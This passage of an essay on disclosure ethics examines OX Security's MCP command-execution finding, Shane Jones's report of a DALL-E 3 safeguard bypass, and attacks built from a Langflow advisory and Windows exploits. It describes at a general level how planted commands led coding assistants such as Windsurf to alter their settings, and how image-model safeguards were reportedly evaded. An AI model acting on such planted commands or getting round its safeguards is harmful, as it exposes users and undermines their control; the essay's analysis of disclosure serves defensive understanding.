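The first figure is roughly the sum of three packages' downloads, which flyingpenguin lists from OX's paper: 73 million for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM (a tool that lets one program use many models) and 22 million for FastMCP. It does not measure how many machines are at risk. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* points out that automated build systems and mirror sites inflate such counts by fetching the same package repeatedly. FastMCP also relies on the SDK's code, so a single installation may count twice. The total also includes downloads by developers who give outsiders no access to the setting.

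The second figure, 7,374 in the paper, is the closest to a count of targets. OX found these servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines on the public internet. flyingpenguin describes them as confirmed vulnerable, while VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes them more cautiously, as public servers with STDIO active. These descriptions aren't equivalent, because some products require a login before anyone can change the setting.

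The 200,000 figure is extrapolated from the servers OX found and is about 27 times as large. If most of the others are behind company firewalls, which would explain why Shodan can't detect them, they would also be harder for outsiders to attack.

The six live services are therefore better evidence than any of the large numbers. They show that real companies made the mistake, which is enough to justify a warning. OX led with 150 million, which made it harder for readers to tell whether they were in danger. Anyone who had put LangFlow on the open internet was certainly in danger, while someone who has installed one calendar tool on a laptop probably isn't.

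### The case that the design is sound

STDIO exists to start programs. Developers often write their own MCP servers, and a launcher that could start only approved programs would be of little use to them. The library checks whether it has started a real MCP server by exchanging messages with the program, which must already be running. The command therefore has to run before the check, although OX emphasizes that order as a problem.

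Someone who already controls the machine gains nothing by putting a command in the setting, since they could type it directly. The Model Context Protocol project bases its security policy on this reasoning. It treats a local server as a program that the user has already chosen to trust, and warns that STDIO "is not a sandbox", meaning that STDIO doesn't confine what the program can do. But the project does accept reports of faulty SDK code that someone can reach through one of MCP's remote connections.

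A reader commenting on Hackaday's *How Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol Allows For Easy Remote Execution* (2026) compared MCP to a web server. An administrator could set up Apache to erase the disk whenever a visitor requests a page, and nobody would blame the web's underlying protocol. If a product let visitors edit that configuration, the fault would lie with its developer.

LangChain's reply adds the most important point, which is that a library receives a command as text and can't tell whether the machine's owner or a stranger wrote it. The application's author does know, and so is best placed to check the command. The US National Security Agency's (NSA) May 2026 guidance on MCP partly supports this view. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the agency attributes much of the risk to how developers implement the protocol. But the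 NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) also warns of gaps that need closing before MCP is safe to use where security is critical.

### The case for changing it

OX's best evidence is how often developers got this wrong. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes the same mistake in more than a dozen products and lists five earlier flaws with the same cause, which other researchers reported during 2025 and 2026. One of the five was in MCP Inspector, the protocol project's own testing tool. If people that close to the design can misuse it, some small teams probably will too. OX made a similar point in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, replying to Anthropic that developers are not security engineers.

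flyingpenguin, whose author has built a rival system for running AI agents securely, regards Flowise as the decisive example, because its developers did what Anthropic says developers should do and still failed. But Flowise also counts against one of OX's own remedies. OX wanted the SDKs to permit only listed commands, which is how Flowise had tried to protect itself. A list in the SDK would have the same hole unless it also controlled what each permitted program could go on to do.

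OX's other suggestions are better. It proposed that developers set the list of available commands in advance and let users choose from it, which would close the hole but stop users from adding their own tools. It also proposed a switch, clearly labelled as dangerous, that a developer must turn on before the SDK will run an arbitrary command. Some developers would turn it on without thinking, but they would see the warning while writing the risky code, whereas Anthropic put its caution in a security notice meant mainly to tell finders what to report. A fourth proposal, that directories verify who publishes each MCP server, addresses the separate problem of malicious downloads.

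OX claimed that a change to the SDKs would have protected millions of users instantly. That overstates the effect, because each product gets the change only when its maintainers install the new version, and a required switch would break existing products until someone edited them. Even so, these are ordinary drawbacks of making a library safer.

Anthropic is right that the SDK breaks no security boundary when the machine's owner chooses the command. The boundary breaks in LangFlow or Letta, and their makers are responsible for fixing it. But a design can work as intended and still lead many competent people to make the same dangerous mistake. Anthropic should have adopted the dangerous-mode switch, whether or not it considered the behaviour a vulnerability, because the switch would have taken little work and probably prevented some of these flaws.

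The word still has practical effects. Windsurf received a CVE number because the planted command ran without the user's approval. OX found that other coding assistants, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, could also be made to change their settings files, but they asked the user to approve the edit first. The vendors considered the behaviour acceptable after that one click, even where users could not see what they were approving. That standard is reasonable only if users can tell what their approval will do.

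### Asking for silence about a denied flaw

A vendor that says a behaviour is intended can't consistently ask for silence to protect its product, because a description of intended behaviour is documentation. Either the behaviour is safe and publication does no harm, or it is dangerous and the vendor is asking people to keep running a risk that it won't describe to them. Anthropic was consistent in not objecting to publication.

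A vendor that says its design is sound has one consistent reason to ask for delay, which is that other companies have used the design unsafely and need time to fix their products. Anthropic could have made that request in April, when several products had no fix. A finder should take such a request seriously if it covers only the products under repair and ends on a definite date.

Anthropic's denial also didn't settle what OX could responsibly publish. OX called the behaviour a critical vulnerability that could give attackers complete control of a system, so it can't say, as someone who agrees with Anthropic could, that it merely described a feature. If it believed that the behaviour was so dangerous, it had to treat instructions for attacking particular products as dangerous too, whatever Anthropic called the behaviour.

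Anthropic's refusal to change the SDKs removed one reason to delay publication, since Anthropic would not use the time to fix the design. Only the makers of individual products could still use the delay to fix their own software.

Bounty terms like Anthropic's, which require written confirmation before a finder discloses anything, can make publishing harder. A vendor that rejects a report as intended behaviour should give that confirmation in the same message. Otherwise, it could keep the finder quiet about something it says is harmless.

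### One design in dozens of products

The general design was already public by April. The specification described it, anyone could read the SDKs' code, and other researchers had published flaws with the same cause. OX's report was more useful to attackers because it listed products in which outsiders could reach the setting and gave the route into each. OX could have explained the cause in full and still withheld most of the detail attackers could use, unlike in Cursor's case, where explaining the cause of the flaw also explained the attack.

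Waiting for every product to be ready wasn't realistic. Suppose each of 30 projects independently has a 90% chance of releasing a fix within 90 days. The chance that all 30 do so is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. A finder who waits for every fix can't publish until the slowest project releases one, and some of these projects had already refused to change anything. Yet publishing as soon as the first fix appears exposes users of the other products.

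OX published with the products in very different states. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* credits the research with more than ten patched vulnerabilities, but the table in OX's announcement marks only three of its ten entries as patched. Combining that table with the firm's advisory and Patch Day Alert's list gives this picture:

| What the maker had done | Products |
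|---|---|
| Released a patch | LiteLLM, Flowise, Bisheng |
| Patched its own online service, while the downloadable version remained vulnerable | DocsGPT, Letta |
| Added a warning but left the behaviour unchanged | Upsonic |
| No fix listed | Agent Zero, Fay, GPT Researcher, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat, LangFlow, Windsurf |

Even some of the patched entries are uncertain. OX's announcement marks Bisheng as patched, while its advisory still lists all versions as affected.

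OX withheld the names of three other vulnerable products and blacked out a detail of one attack. It did not explain in the advisory why it protected those three products but not LangFlow. OX reported the flaw to LangFlow's maintainers on 11 January and tried repeatedly to reach them, but got a direct acknowledgement only on 18 March. It then published how an attacker could exploit the missing login, along with the part of the code that handled the setting, 94 days after the first report but only 28 days after the acknowledgement.

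LangFlow's users needed to know only that strangers could take over any copy reachable from the internet, and that they should take theirs offline or put it behind a login. OX gave similar advice in its announcement and also recommended running such tools in a sandbox. Users could follow this advice without knowing the details of the attack. Because LangFlow's code is public, a skilled attacker could have worked out the attack anyway, but withholding the details would have slowed less skilled ones.

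OX needed worked examples because Anthropic, LangChain and FastMCP all denied there was a problem, and few people would have been persuaded without evidence. It could have taken those examples from patched products. The LiteLLM example would have shown that a real product let users run arbitrary commands, and the Flowise example would have shown that a careful developer's precautions had failed. For unpatched products, OX could have published the product's name and a mitigation, then added the details after a fix was released or a later deadline passed.

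The case for publishing the general finding is much stronger. According to flyingpenguin, more than 32,000 code repositories depend on the affected packages, and OX couldn't write to all their owners. If Anthropic had changed the SDKs, the new versions would have carried a warning to these developers. Since it refused, public notice was the only practical way to reach them. Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor at Ulster University, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* that the researchers had done the right thing.

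OX Security's customers may have had an advantage while everyone else waited. The company sells a product that looks for this mistake in code, and advertises that it covers new threats of this kind before public disclosure. A firm can reasonably protect its customers early, but doing so gives it a commercial reason to accept a long embargo, and it should tell the affected projects if it does this.

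The MCP project has a procedure for flaws that affect several of its SDKs. Maintainers who receive a report check whether the other SDKs share the problem, then coordinate to release fixes and advisories together. This would have suited a flaw present in all ten languages, but the procedure applies only to reports the project accepts as vulnerabilities, and it doesn't cover products that other companies build with the SDKs.

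### Changes since April

More products have received fixes since OX published. MCP Playground Online's *MCP stdio RCE vulnerability* lists Windsurf and LangFlow among the fixed products, although OX's advisory names no safe version of either.

There is no sign that the protocol's maintainers have adopted any of OX's proposals for the SDKs. The largest revision of MCP since its launch came out on 28 July 2026 and changed how remote servers handle traffic and logins. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that it shifts security enforcement from the protocol towards the developers who use it, which is the reverse of what OX had asked for. But the question of confining local programs remains open, and the MCP project lists it as a matter for the working group that maintains its connection methods.

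## DALL-E 3: an engineer is told to take down a public warning

Unlike the researchers at Mindgard and OX Security, Shane Jones could have lost his job over his warning. He was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft in December 2023, when he asked OpenAI in a public post to suspend DALL-E 3, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Microsoft used DALL-E 3 in its own image tools, including Copilot Designer, and had an observer on OpenAI's board. Microsoft told Jones to delete the post.

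### From the first report to the Federal Trade Commission

Jones was testing DALL-E 3 as part of his own research when he found a way past some of the safeguards against harmful images. He told his managers on 1 December, and they asked him to file a report in Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The team handling the report replied the same day, explaining that it watched for threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts. It suggested that he try OpenAI's website and closed the case. Jones later gave the reply to GeekWire.

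Jones sent the details to OpenAI through its website on Saturday 9 December. By the following Thursday he had heard nothing, so he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn and informed his managers. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter deleted immediately and would email its reasons. Jones deleted it. According to his *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), which collects his letters, the department never sent its reasons, although he asked for them repeatedly and offered to help fix the flaw.

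In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members commonly used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. On 30 January, Jones wrote to Washington State's two senators, a congressman and the state's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. He told them the images were the kind of abuse he had warned about and that Microsoft had tried to silence him. He later met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

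He also kept raising the issue inside Microsoft. In February he wrote a post on the company's internal network calling for the withdrawal of Copilot Designer, and the post received more than 70,000 views. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. He asked the committee to investigate whether Microsoft's legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him remove his letter.

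### A warning that nobody could check

In the LinkedIn letter, Jones wrote that a vulnerability let people use DALL-E 3 to make disturbing, violent images, that he had reported it to both companies, and that it still worked that morning. He didn't describe the technique, so an attacker who read the letter would have learned only that the safeguards could be bypassed, which most people who look for such tricks would have assumed anyway.

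Microsoft therefore couldn't have justified the deletion as a way to keep a working method from attackers. It may have worried about its relationship with OpenAI, or about readers mistaking an engineer's view for the company's, although Jones had written that the opinions were his own. Whatever its reason was, Microsoft should have told him.

But leaving out the technique also meant that readers couldn't tell who was right. When GeekWire reported on the January letter, Microsoft replied that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems either. Jones said the same evening that he would welcome the chance to help OpenAI fix the vulnerability, so he evidently still believed it existed. Neowin's *A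 Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues* pointed out that his letter to the politicians contained no specifics either.

Jones and the companies may have disagreed because Jones was mistaken, or because the technique had stopped working before the companies tested it. They may also have meant different things. Jones claimed to have bypassed some of the safeguards, and OpenAI described several, including filtered training data, refusals of certain requests and a check on each finished image. A technique could get past one of these and produce a picture that Jones found appalling but that OpenAI's rules allowed. Anyone who had the technique could have investigated these possibilities in an afternoon, but everyone else had to decide whether to believe Jones or two companies with a commercial interest in the product.

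OpenAI could have helped settle the matter by telling Jones he could describe the technique, since OpenAI itself said it bypassed nothing. Jones could have let a journalist or an academic try the technique in private and report whether it worked. That would have given the public an independent opinion without giving attackers the method. Publishing a few of the pictures without the prompts would have been easier but less convincing, because readers could not have known what requests produced them.

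### Examples that anyone could try

By March, Jones's main complaint was one that outsiders could check. He told the FTC that Copilot Designer added harmful content to pictures when users hadn't asked for it. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman. He sent Microsoft's board an archive of more than 200 troubling images. OpenAI had disclosed a tendency to sexualise women when it released DALL-E 3, so the companies could hardly deny the problem.

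Publishing these prompts carried little risk, because the complaint was that people got such pictures without trying. Publishing them also let the news channel CNBC replicate Jones's results, as GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* reports. By 8 March, two days after the letters, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts, including "pro choice", which had produced demons and monsters. The tool also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that repeated violations could get them blocked. The Decoder (2024), relaying CNBC's report, adds that the tool still produced violent car crashes and Disney characters, so Microsoft had blocked particular wordings without fixing the model's underlying tendencies.

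Publicity probably caused these changes. Jones had complained about the rifle pictures inside Microsoft at least twice by mid-February, and the company acted only when the press took an interest. The evidence that his original report led to changes is weaker. Microsoft strengthened Designer's safeguards in January, but only after the Swift images, and it said it had found no evidence that Designer had made them.

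Jones also told the Associated Press that people using DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful pictures, because OpenAI had added stronger safeguards there (Fortune, 2024). If he was right, Microsoft could have reduced the harm in its own product without waiting for OpenAI to change the model. Sending him to OpenAI in December was reasonable for a flaw in the model, but Microsoft was a vendor too and needed to check its own tools.

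### What an employee owes an employer

People who work for a company normally owe it some loyalty, which includes not damaging it over a problem it would willingly fix. They must also keep its secrets, because engineers can't discuss a product's weaknesses frankly if any colleague might publish the conversation, and because attackers could use what was published. They should generally raise a problem internally first, partly because they may be wrong. Someone on one team often doesn't know that another team is already working on a repair.

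None of this obliges an employee to help conceal a serious danger from the people exposed to it. The duty of confidentiality hardly applied to Jones in December, because he had tested a publicly available product and revealed almost nothing about Microsoft except that he had reported the flaw. The duty of loyalty applied more strongly, since he was asking for a model that his employer's products depended on to be withdrawn.

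Some companies have tried to extend these duties by contract. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. Such a promise has little moral force when the company obtains it by threatening to take back pay the employee has already earned. A non-disparagement promise also covers criticism that reveals no secrets.

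The best-known account of when an employee may go public comes from the philosopher Richard De George, in *Business Ethics* (1982). De George argued that going public is permissible if the product threatens serious harm to the public, the employee has told a superior, and, after the superior failed to act, the employee has exhausted the other internal channels, up to the board if necessary. It becomes a duty only if the employee also has documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that publicity will lead to the necessary change. The standard for a duty is higher because whistleblowers often lose their jobs, and it would be too much to demand that sacrifice for a warning nobody will believe or act on.

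### Whether Jones met the conditions

**Serious harm.** Fake sexual images seriously harm the real people they depict. If Jones's technique made them easier to produce, it met this condition, but in December he wrote about violent and disturbing pictures in general and their effect on vulnerable people's mental health. That harm is real but harder to measure, and it was a weak basis for demanding the suspension of the whole model. He later also made much more modest requests, asking Microsoft to add a warning and to change the Android app's rating from "Everyone" to "Mature 17+". The pictures he had collected were ample reason for those changes.

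By 14 December, Jones had tried two channels at Microsoft, one of which had closed his case within a day. Mindgard gave Cursor seven months, but Jones had given OpenAI less than four working days. That would have been far too short if his letter had included the technique. Because he left it out, his haste put users at little risk, though it was perhaps unfair to OpenAI.

By March, Jones had also written to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and met the managers in charge of Copilot Designer. He told the board that the office's reporting address forwarded to five employees, that he got no tracking number, and that a senior leader for the product had said reports sent there didn't reach them. He wrote to the board and the FTC on the same day. On a strict reading of De George's conditions, he should have waited for the board's answer before writing to the FTC. But after three months of reporting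 the problem, he had little reason to expect one more internal letter to be enough.

**Evidence.** Jones may have had convincing evidence in December, but he didn't show it to the public. De George's condition is hard to meet for anyone reporting a dangerous flaw in an AI system, because the best proof is often the detail an attacker wants. Jones could meet the condition privately by showing the technique to the companies or to Senate staff. In March he could also meet it publicly, because his examples were safe to print.

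**A reasonable chance of effect.** OpenAI's board could suspend DALL-E 3, but it was unlikely to do so in response to a letter that gave it no new evidence. Jones doesn't know whether the board ever saw the letter. The March letters had a better chance and did get some prompts blocked. *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, notes that Microsoft never withdrew the product and that no public record shows whether Microsoft or the FTC acted on his other requests.

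Jones was therefore entitled to publish in December, but only because he revealed so little. He had a much stronger case in March. He also responded sensibly when Microsoft told him to delete the post. Deleting it respected the company's authority over what its staff say in public, and writing to elected officials prevented Microsoft from using that authority to suppress his complaint.

### Which laws protect AI whistleblowers

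Jones told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection if he needed it. He kept his job, so no court had to decide whether he qualified for that protection. The safe harbours that some companies offer outside researchers would have been little use to him, because they don't stop an employer from dismissing its own staff.

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws on advanced AI that now protect employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. Under the law, frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or use contracts to prevent such reports. The text published by FindLaw covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague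 with the power to investigate, but not a post on LinkedIn.

The law also sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk, which must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a model helping a human to commit a cyberattack doesn't count, however large the attack. If a catastrophic risk involves no lawbreaking, the law protects only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report it. It leaves out contractors, even though companies often hire them to test models. Jones's complaint about harmful pictures would have fallen far below the threshold even if he had worked in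 California.

For employees who do qualify, SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps because an employer can usually offer another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is true. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report, which would have spared Jones some of his trouble.

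New York's general whistleblower law is broader in one respect. It protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois adopted protections for AI employees on 6 July 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027.

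There is no equivalent federal law for employees of private AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill uses "AI security vulnerability" for lapses that could let outsiders steal or hack AI technology, so a way past an image filter probably wouldn't count. An employee could still report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public, a much easier standard to meet than California's. Had the bill been law, Jones might have been able to rely on that provision when he wrote to the FTC. Congress could also weaken state laws. A separate House proposal would replace the frontier safety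 laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further in one way, because it can protect people who go public. They must reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in a field the directive covers, which from 2 August 2026 includes breaches of the AI Act. An employee must normally report to the authorities first, and may go public only if the authorities don't take adequate action, usually within three months. Exceptions include an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. Jones posted his letter 13 days after his first report and before contacting any authority, so under these rules he would have had to show that violent pictures were such a danger.

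## Langflow and Windows: what attackers did with published details

Unlike Shane Jones's open letter, the publications in two cases from spring 2026 contained details that attackers could use. In March, the maintainers of the workflow builder Langflow issued an advisory that described a serious flaw but included no exploit code. In April, a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse began releasing working exploits for Windows flaws that Microsoft had not fixed.

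The Windows flaws are included only for comparison, since they are not AI flaws. Attackers got finished tools from Nightmare Eclipse, but only a description from Langflow's advisory. Nightmare Eclipse defended his releases by citing Microsoft's treatment of him, which raises the question of whether a vendor's bad behaviour can justify putting its users at risk.

### The Langflow advisory

Langflow users can make a workflow public so that visitors can run it without logging in. The part of the program that served these visitors also accepted workflows that visitors submitted, and it ran any code inside them, so an attacker could take control of the machine with a single web request. This flaw was separate from the open settings page that OX Security described a month later.

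Aviral Srivastava, the researcher who found the flaw, reported it on 26 February and told The Hacker News (2026) that exploiting it was "extremely easy". Langflow's maintainers published their advisory on 17 March, identifying the vulnerable part of the program and explaining how an attacker could get code into it. Nobody defied the vendor here, but the case is good evidence of what attackers can do with only a description.

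Within hours, the security firm Sysdig set up decoy servers (honeypots) with several cloud companies and ran vulnerable copies of Langflow on them. No real customer used these servers, so anyone who sent them code was almost certainly probing for the flaw. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attempt about 20 hours after the advisory appeared. Over 48 hours, attempts came from six internet addresses.

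In the first hour of attacks, four IP addresses sent the same test, which tried to make the server run a harmless command and report the result. Sysdig thinks one operator was probably using all four. The requests apparently came from a popular scanning tool that needs a template for each flaw. The tool's official collection had no template for this flaw, so somebody had probably written one privately within a day.

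Over the next three hours, attackers with their own scripts began exploring the decoys. One listed files, searched for login details and tried to make the server download a second program from a machine prepared in advance. Between 24 and 30 hours after the advisory, someone using another IP address copied the server's settings and the files in which Langflow users commonly keep secrets. Sysdig says the attackers took keys and login details. On a real Langflow server, these typically give access to the owner's databases, cloud accounts and paid AI services.

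The two addresses sent what they stole to the same place, so all six addresses may have belonged to as few as two attackers. Thefts from decoys harm nobody directly, but attackers also targeted real systems. On 25 March the cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

Sysdig concluded that the attackers had built their exploits from the advisory, because it contained enough detail and nobody had posted exploit code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The scanning requests also carried the flaw's CVE number, so those attackers had learned of the flaw from its disclosure. But they may also have studied Langflow's source code, which is public, or the change that repaired the flaw. Sysdig's record doesn't show whether anyone used AI.

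### Which Langflow version was safe

Anyone trying to patch Langflow quickly would have found contradictory advice about which version was safe. The release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and the US National Vulnerability Database treated that version as safe. But the maintainers' advisory named 1.9.0, which they had not yet released.

In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), researchers at the software security company JFrog, ran a public proof of concept against version 1.8.2 in both of the forms that users could download, and found that it still worked. It failed against a development build of 1.9.0, and the maintainers confirmed that 1.9.0 was the version with the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-33017*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, also lists 1.9.0 as the fix, but it still links to the 1.8.2 release.

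On 26 March, nine days after the advisory, users therefore still had no finished release that fixed the flaw. Those who had quickly installed 1.8.2 were still exposed but had reason to think they were safe. The public proof of concept helped by showing that the supposed fix didn't work. Engelberg and Ouzan could probably have written their own test from the advisory, as the attackers had, but many people who run Langflow could not.

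The maintainers would have done better to release 1.9.0 before explaining the flaw, or to first warn users to take Langflow off the open internet. Developing the fix in public might have revealed the flaw within days, but a few days would have helped users who acted on the warning.

The attacks also make OX Security's choice in April harder to defend. Four weeks before OX published a route into Langflow's settings page, attackers had taken less than a day to build working exploits from another description of a Langflow flaw, so OX had good reason to expect attackers to do the same with its details.

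### Working exploits for Windows

Nightmare Eclipse released an exploit called BlueHammer on 2 April and two more, RedSun and UnDefend, later that month. BlueHammer and RedSun abuse Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. UnDefend stops Defender from receiving updates. An attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine to use any of the three.

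The security firm Huntress found BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend while investigating a real intrusion. On 10 April, eight days after BlueHammer's release, Defender blocked a program that Huntress later identified as a build of Nightmare Eclipse's public code. RedSun and UnDefend turned up on 16 April, when neither had a patch. The intruder had probably entered through the organisation's remote-access system, using a real user's login details.

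None of the tools appears to have achieved its purpose. BlueHammer didn't extract any passwords, RedSun didn't replace the system file it needed to, and Huntress quickly shut UnDefend down. The intruder also asked UnDefend for a help page and an "aggressive" mode, neither of which existed, and misspelled "aggressive". Someone who made those mistakes probably couldn't have built the tools from a description. BlueHammer depends on pausing Defender at exactly the right moment, which is far harder to work out than Langflow's single web request, so publishing the finished code saved attackers much more work.

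Microsoft has confirmed in its advisories that attackers used all three in live intrusions, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more*, and CISA lists all three in its catalogue. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) counts ten Windows exploits between 2 April and 8 September, but CISA's catalogue still listed only these three, not the later releases.

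| Exploits | Released | Evidence of use in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | 2 April | Huntress saw it on 10 April; Microsoft and CISA also confirm its use |
| RedSun, UnDefend | April | Huntress saw both on 16 April; Microsoft and CISA also confirm their use |
| YellowKey, GreenPlasma, MiniPlasma | May | None confirmed by late May, and none in CISA's catalogue by mid-September |
| RoguePlanet, LegacyHive, ShieldBreak, ShieldCrash | By 8 September | None in CISA's catalogue by mid-September |
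| SignDrop | November | Microsoft said in November that it had seen none |

Working code made attacks easier but did not guarantee them. SignDrop, the latest of these releases, may be less useful to attackers than its finder suggested. He estimated that nearly 80% of Windows installations were vulnerable, but Clubic's *Cette nouvelle faille zero-day détourne un dispositif de sécurité de Windows 11* reports that the analyst Will Dormann could reproduce the attack on only one of his many test machines.

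### Two accounts of the quarrel

In the spring, Nightmare Eclipse accused Microsoft of deleting his account with its Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws. He also said Microsoft had withheld bounty payments and removed his name from at least one advisory. He said he had tried to report the flaws privately and nobody had answered.

Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) disputes this. The company wrote that it had not received the details before their release, and that putting exploit code for unfixed flaws into criminals' hands was "never justifiable". It also said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". A spokesperson said that Microsoft does not remove accounts from its reporting portal and couldn't tell which account he meant. Outsiders have not seen the messages between him and Microsoft,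 as CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Doubles Down on Opposition to Public Disclosure* notes. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, banned him on 23 May.

In September he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of the Security Response Center in Germany. His account, which Burnel summarises, is more about his dismissal than his reports. Microsoft told him in September 2024 that it wanted him to leave. He published an email in which a Microsoft vice president said the security team feared he had put customers at risk by telling outsiders about a vulnerability. Naceri says nobody ever told him which vulnerability or which outsiders.

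Naceri turned down a settlement because he wanted to stay in Germany. He says the offer eventually reached €55,000 plus a year's salary. He challenged his dismissal in Cologne's labour court, which upheld it. He says the case cost more than $200,000.

Parts of this story are hard to rely on. *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, reports that Naceri admitted lying when he said Microsoft had sued him. He also said in September that the dispute was never about bounties, though his complaints in the spring had included unpaid bounties. By mid-September, Microsoft had not publicly answered his account of the dismissal. The ruling counts in Microsoft's favour, but if Naceri is right that the company gave the court no details, it is weak evidence that he leaked anything.

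His complaints about how Microsoft handles reports are more plausible, because others have made similar ones. In 2024, the Zero Day Initiative criticised Microsoft for patching a flaw without acknowledging that the Initiative had reported it. A researcher at the security company Check Point said Microsoft had not told him when it fixed a bug he had reported.

Many security researchers also objected to the mention of the Digital Crimes Unit. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, called the legal threat "a new low", although HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher* notes that he did not support the releases. Microsoft later said it would not pursue researchers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns*.

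### Whether ill treatment can justify the risk

If everything Naceri says about his dismissal is true, Microsoft owes him an explanation and perhaps compensation. But his exploits endangered Microsoft's customers, who owe him nothing. A school that runs Windows, for example, had no part in his dismissal and could not reverse it.

A vendor weakens the case for waiting when it ignores a finder's reports or shuts him out, as Cursor did with Mindgard. But Naceri seems to have had other private ways to report his findings. Microsoft says its portal accepts reports from anyone, whatever their history with the company. The Zero Day Initiative, which had credited him with discoveries since 2020, could also have passed his findings on to Microsoft. If both had failed, he could have warned the public and shown the exploits privately to an independent analyst, who could have confirmed that they worked.

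The timing of the releases suggests that protecting users was not his main aim. Almost all of them came within hours of Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly update day, which left users with the longest possible wait for the next update. *Восемь 0-day против Microsoft* (Хакер, 2026) reports that he had promised to answer each patch with another exploit, which would have put users in new danger every time Microsoft fixed a flaw. In September he also released exploits for CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast products (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). Nothing Microsoft had done to him could justify exposing those companies' customers.

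Naceri's case for going public was strongest for MiniPlasma. Clubic's *Microsoft tente-t-il de faire taire un chercheur ?* (2026) cites an analysis by the security company Barracuda Networks, which found that Google's Project Zero had identified the underlying flaw in 2020 and that the fix had apparently never reached Windows 11. If so, Microsoft had already had more than five years to fix it, and users deserved to know. A working exploit made it impossible to deny that the flaw remained, but Naceri could have tried publishing only the flaw's history and a demonstration first.

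Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first bounty programme, offered a partial defence of finders who publish this way. She didn't recommend imitating Naceri, but argued that "non-disclosure is far worse" and that vendors' threats drive finders towards it. Someone who stays silent or sells the flaw leaves users with no warning, and Naceri said he could have made a great deal of money by selling. The risk that finders will do either is a strong reason for vendors to treat them fairly and not threaten them. It doesn't justify releasing the exploits, because Naceri had choices besides silence and full disclosure.

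Microsoft's "never" still goes a little too far. The Langflow proof of concept may well have done more good than harm, because it showed that a supposed fix didn't work while attacks were already under way and no complete fix existed. A vendor's poor handling of a report, unlike a grievance about a lost job, can justify publishing sooner and sometimes in more detail.

### How AI shortens the path from hint to exploit

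Attackers with enough skill and time could build an exploit from a description long before language models existed. With AI, they need less of both. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found in August 2026 that very little information was now enough to build an exploit.

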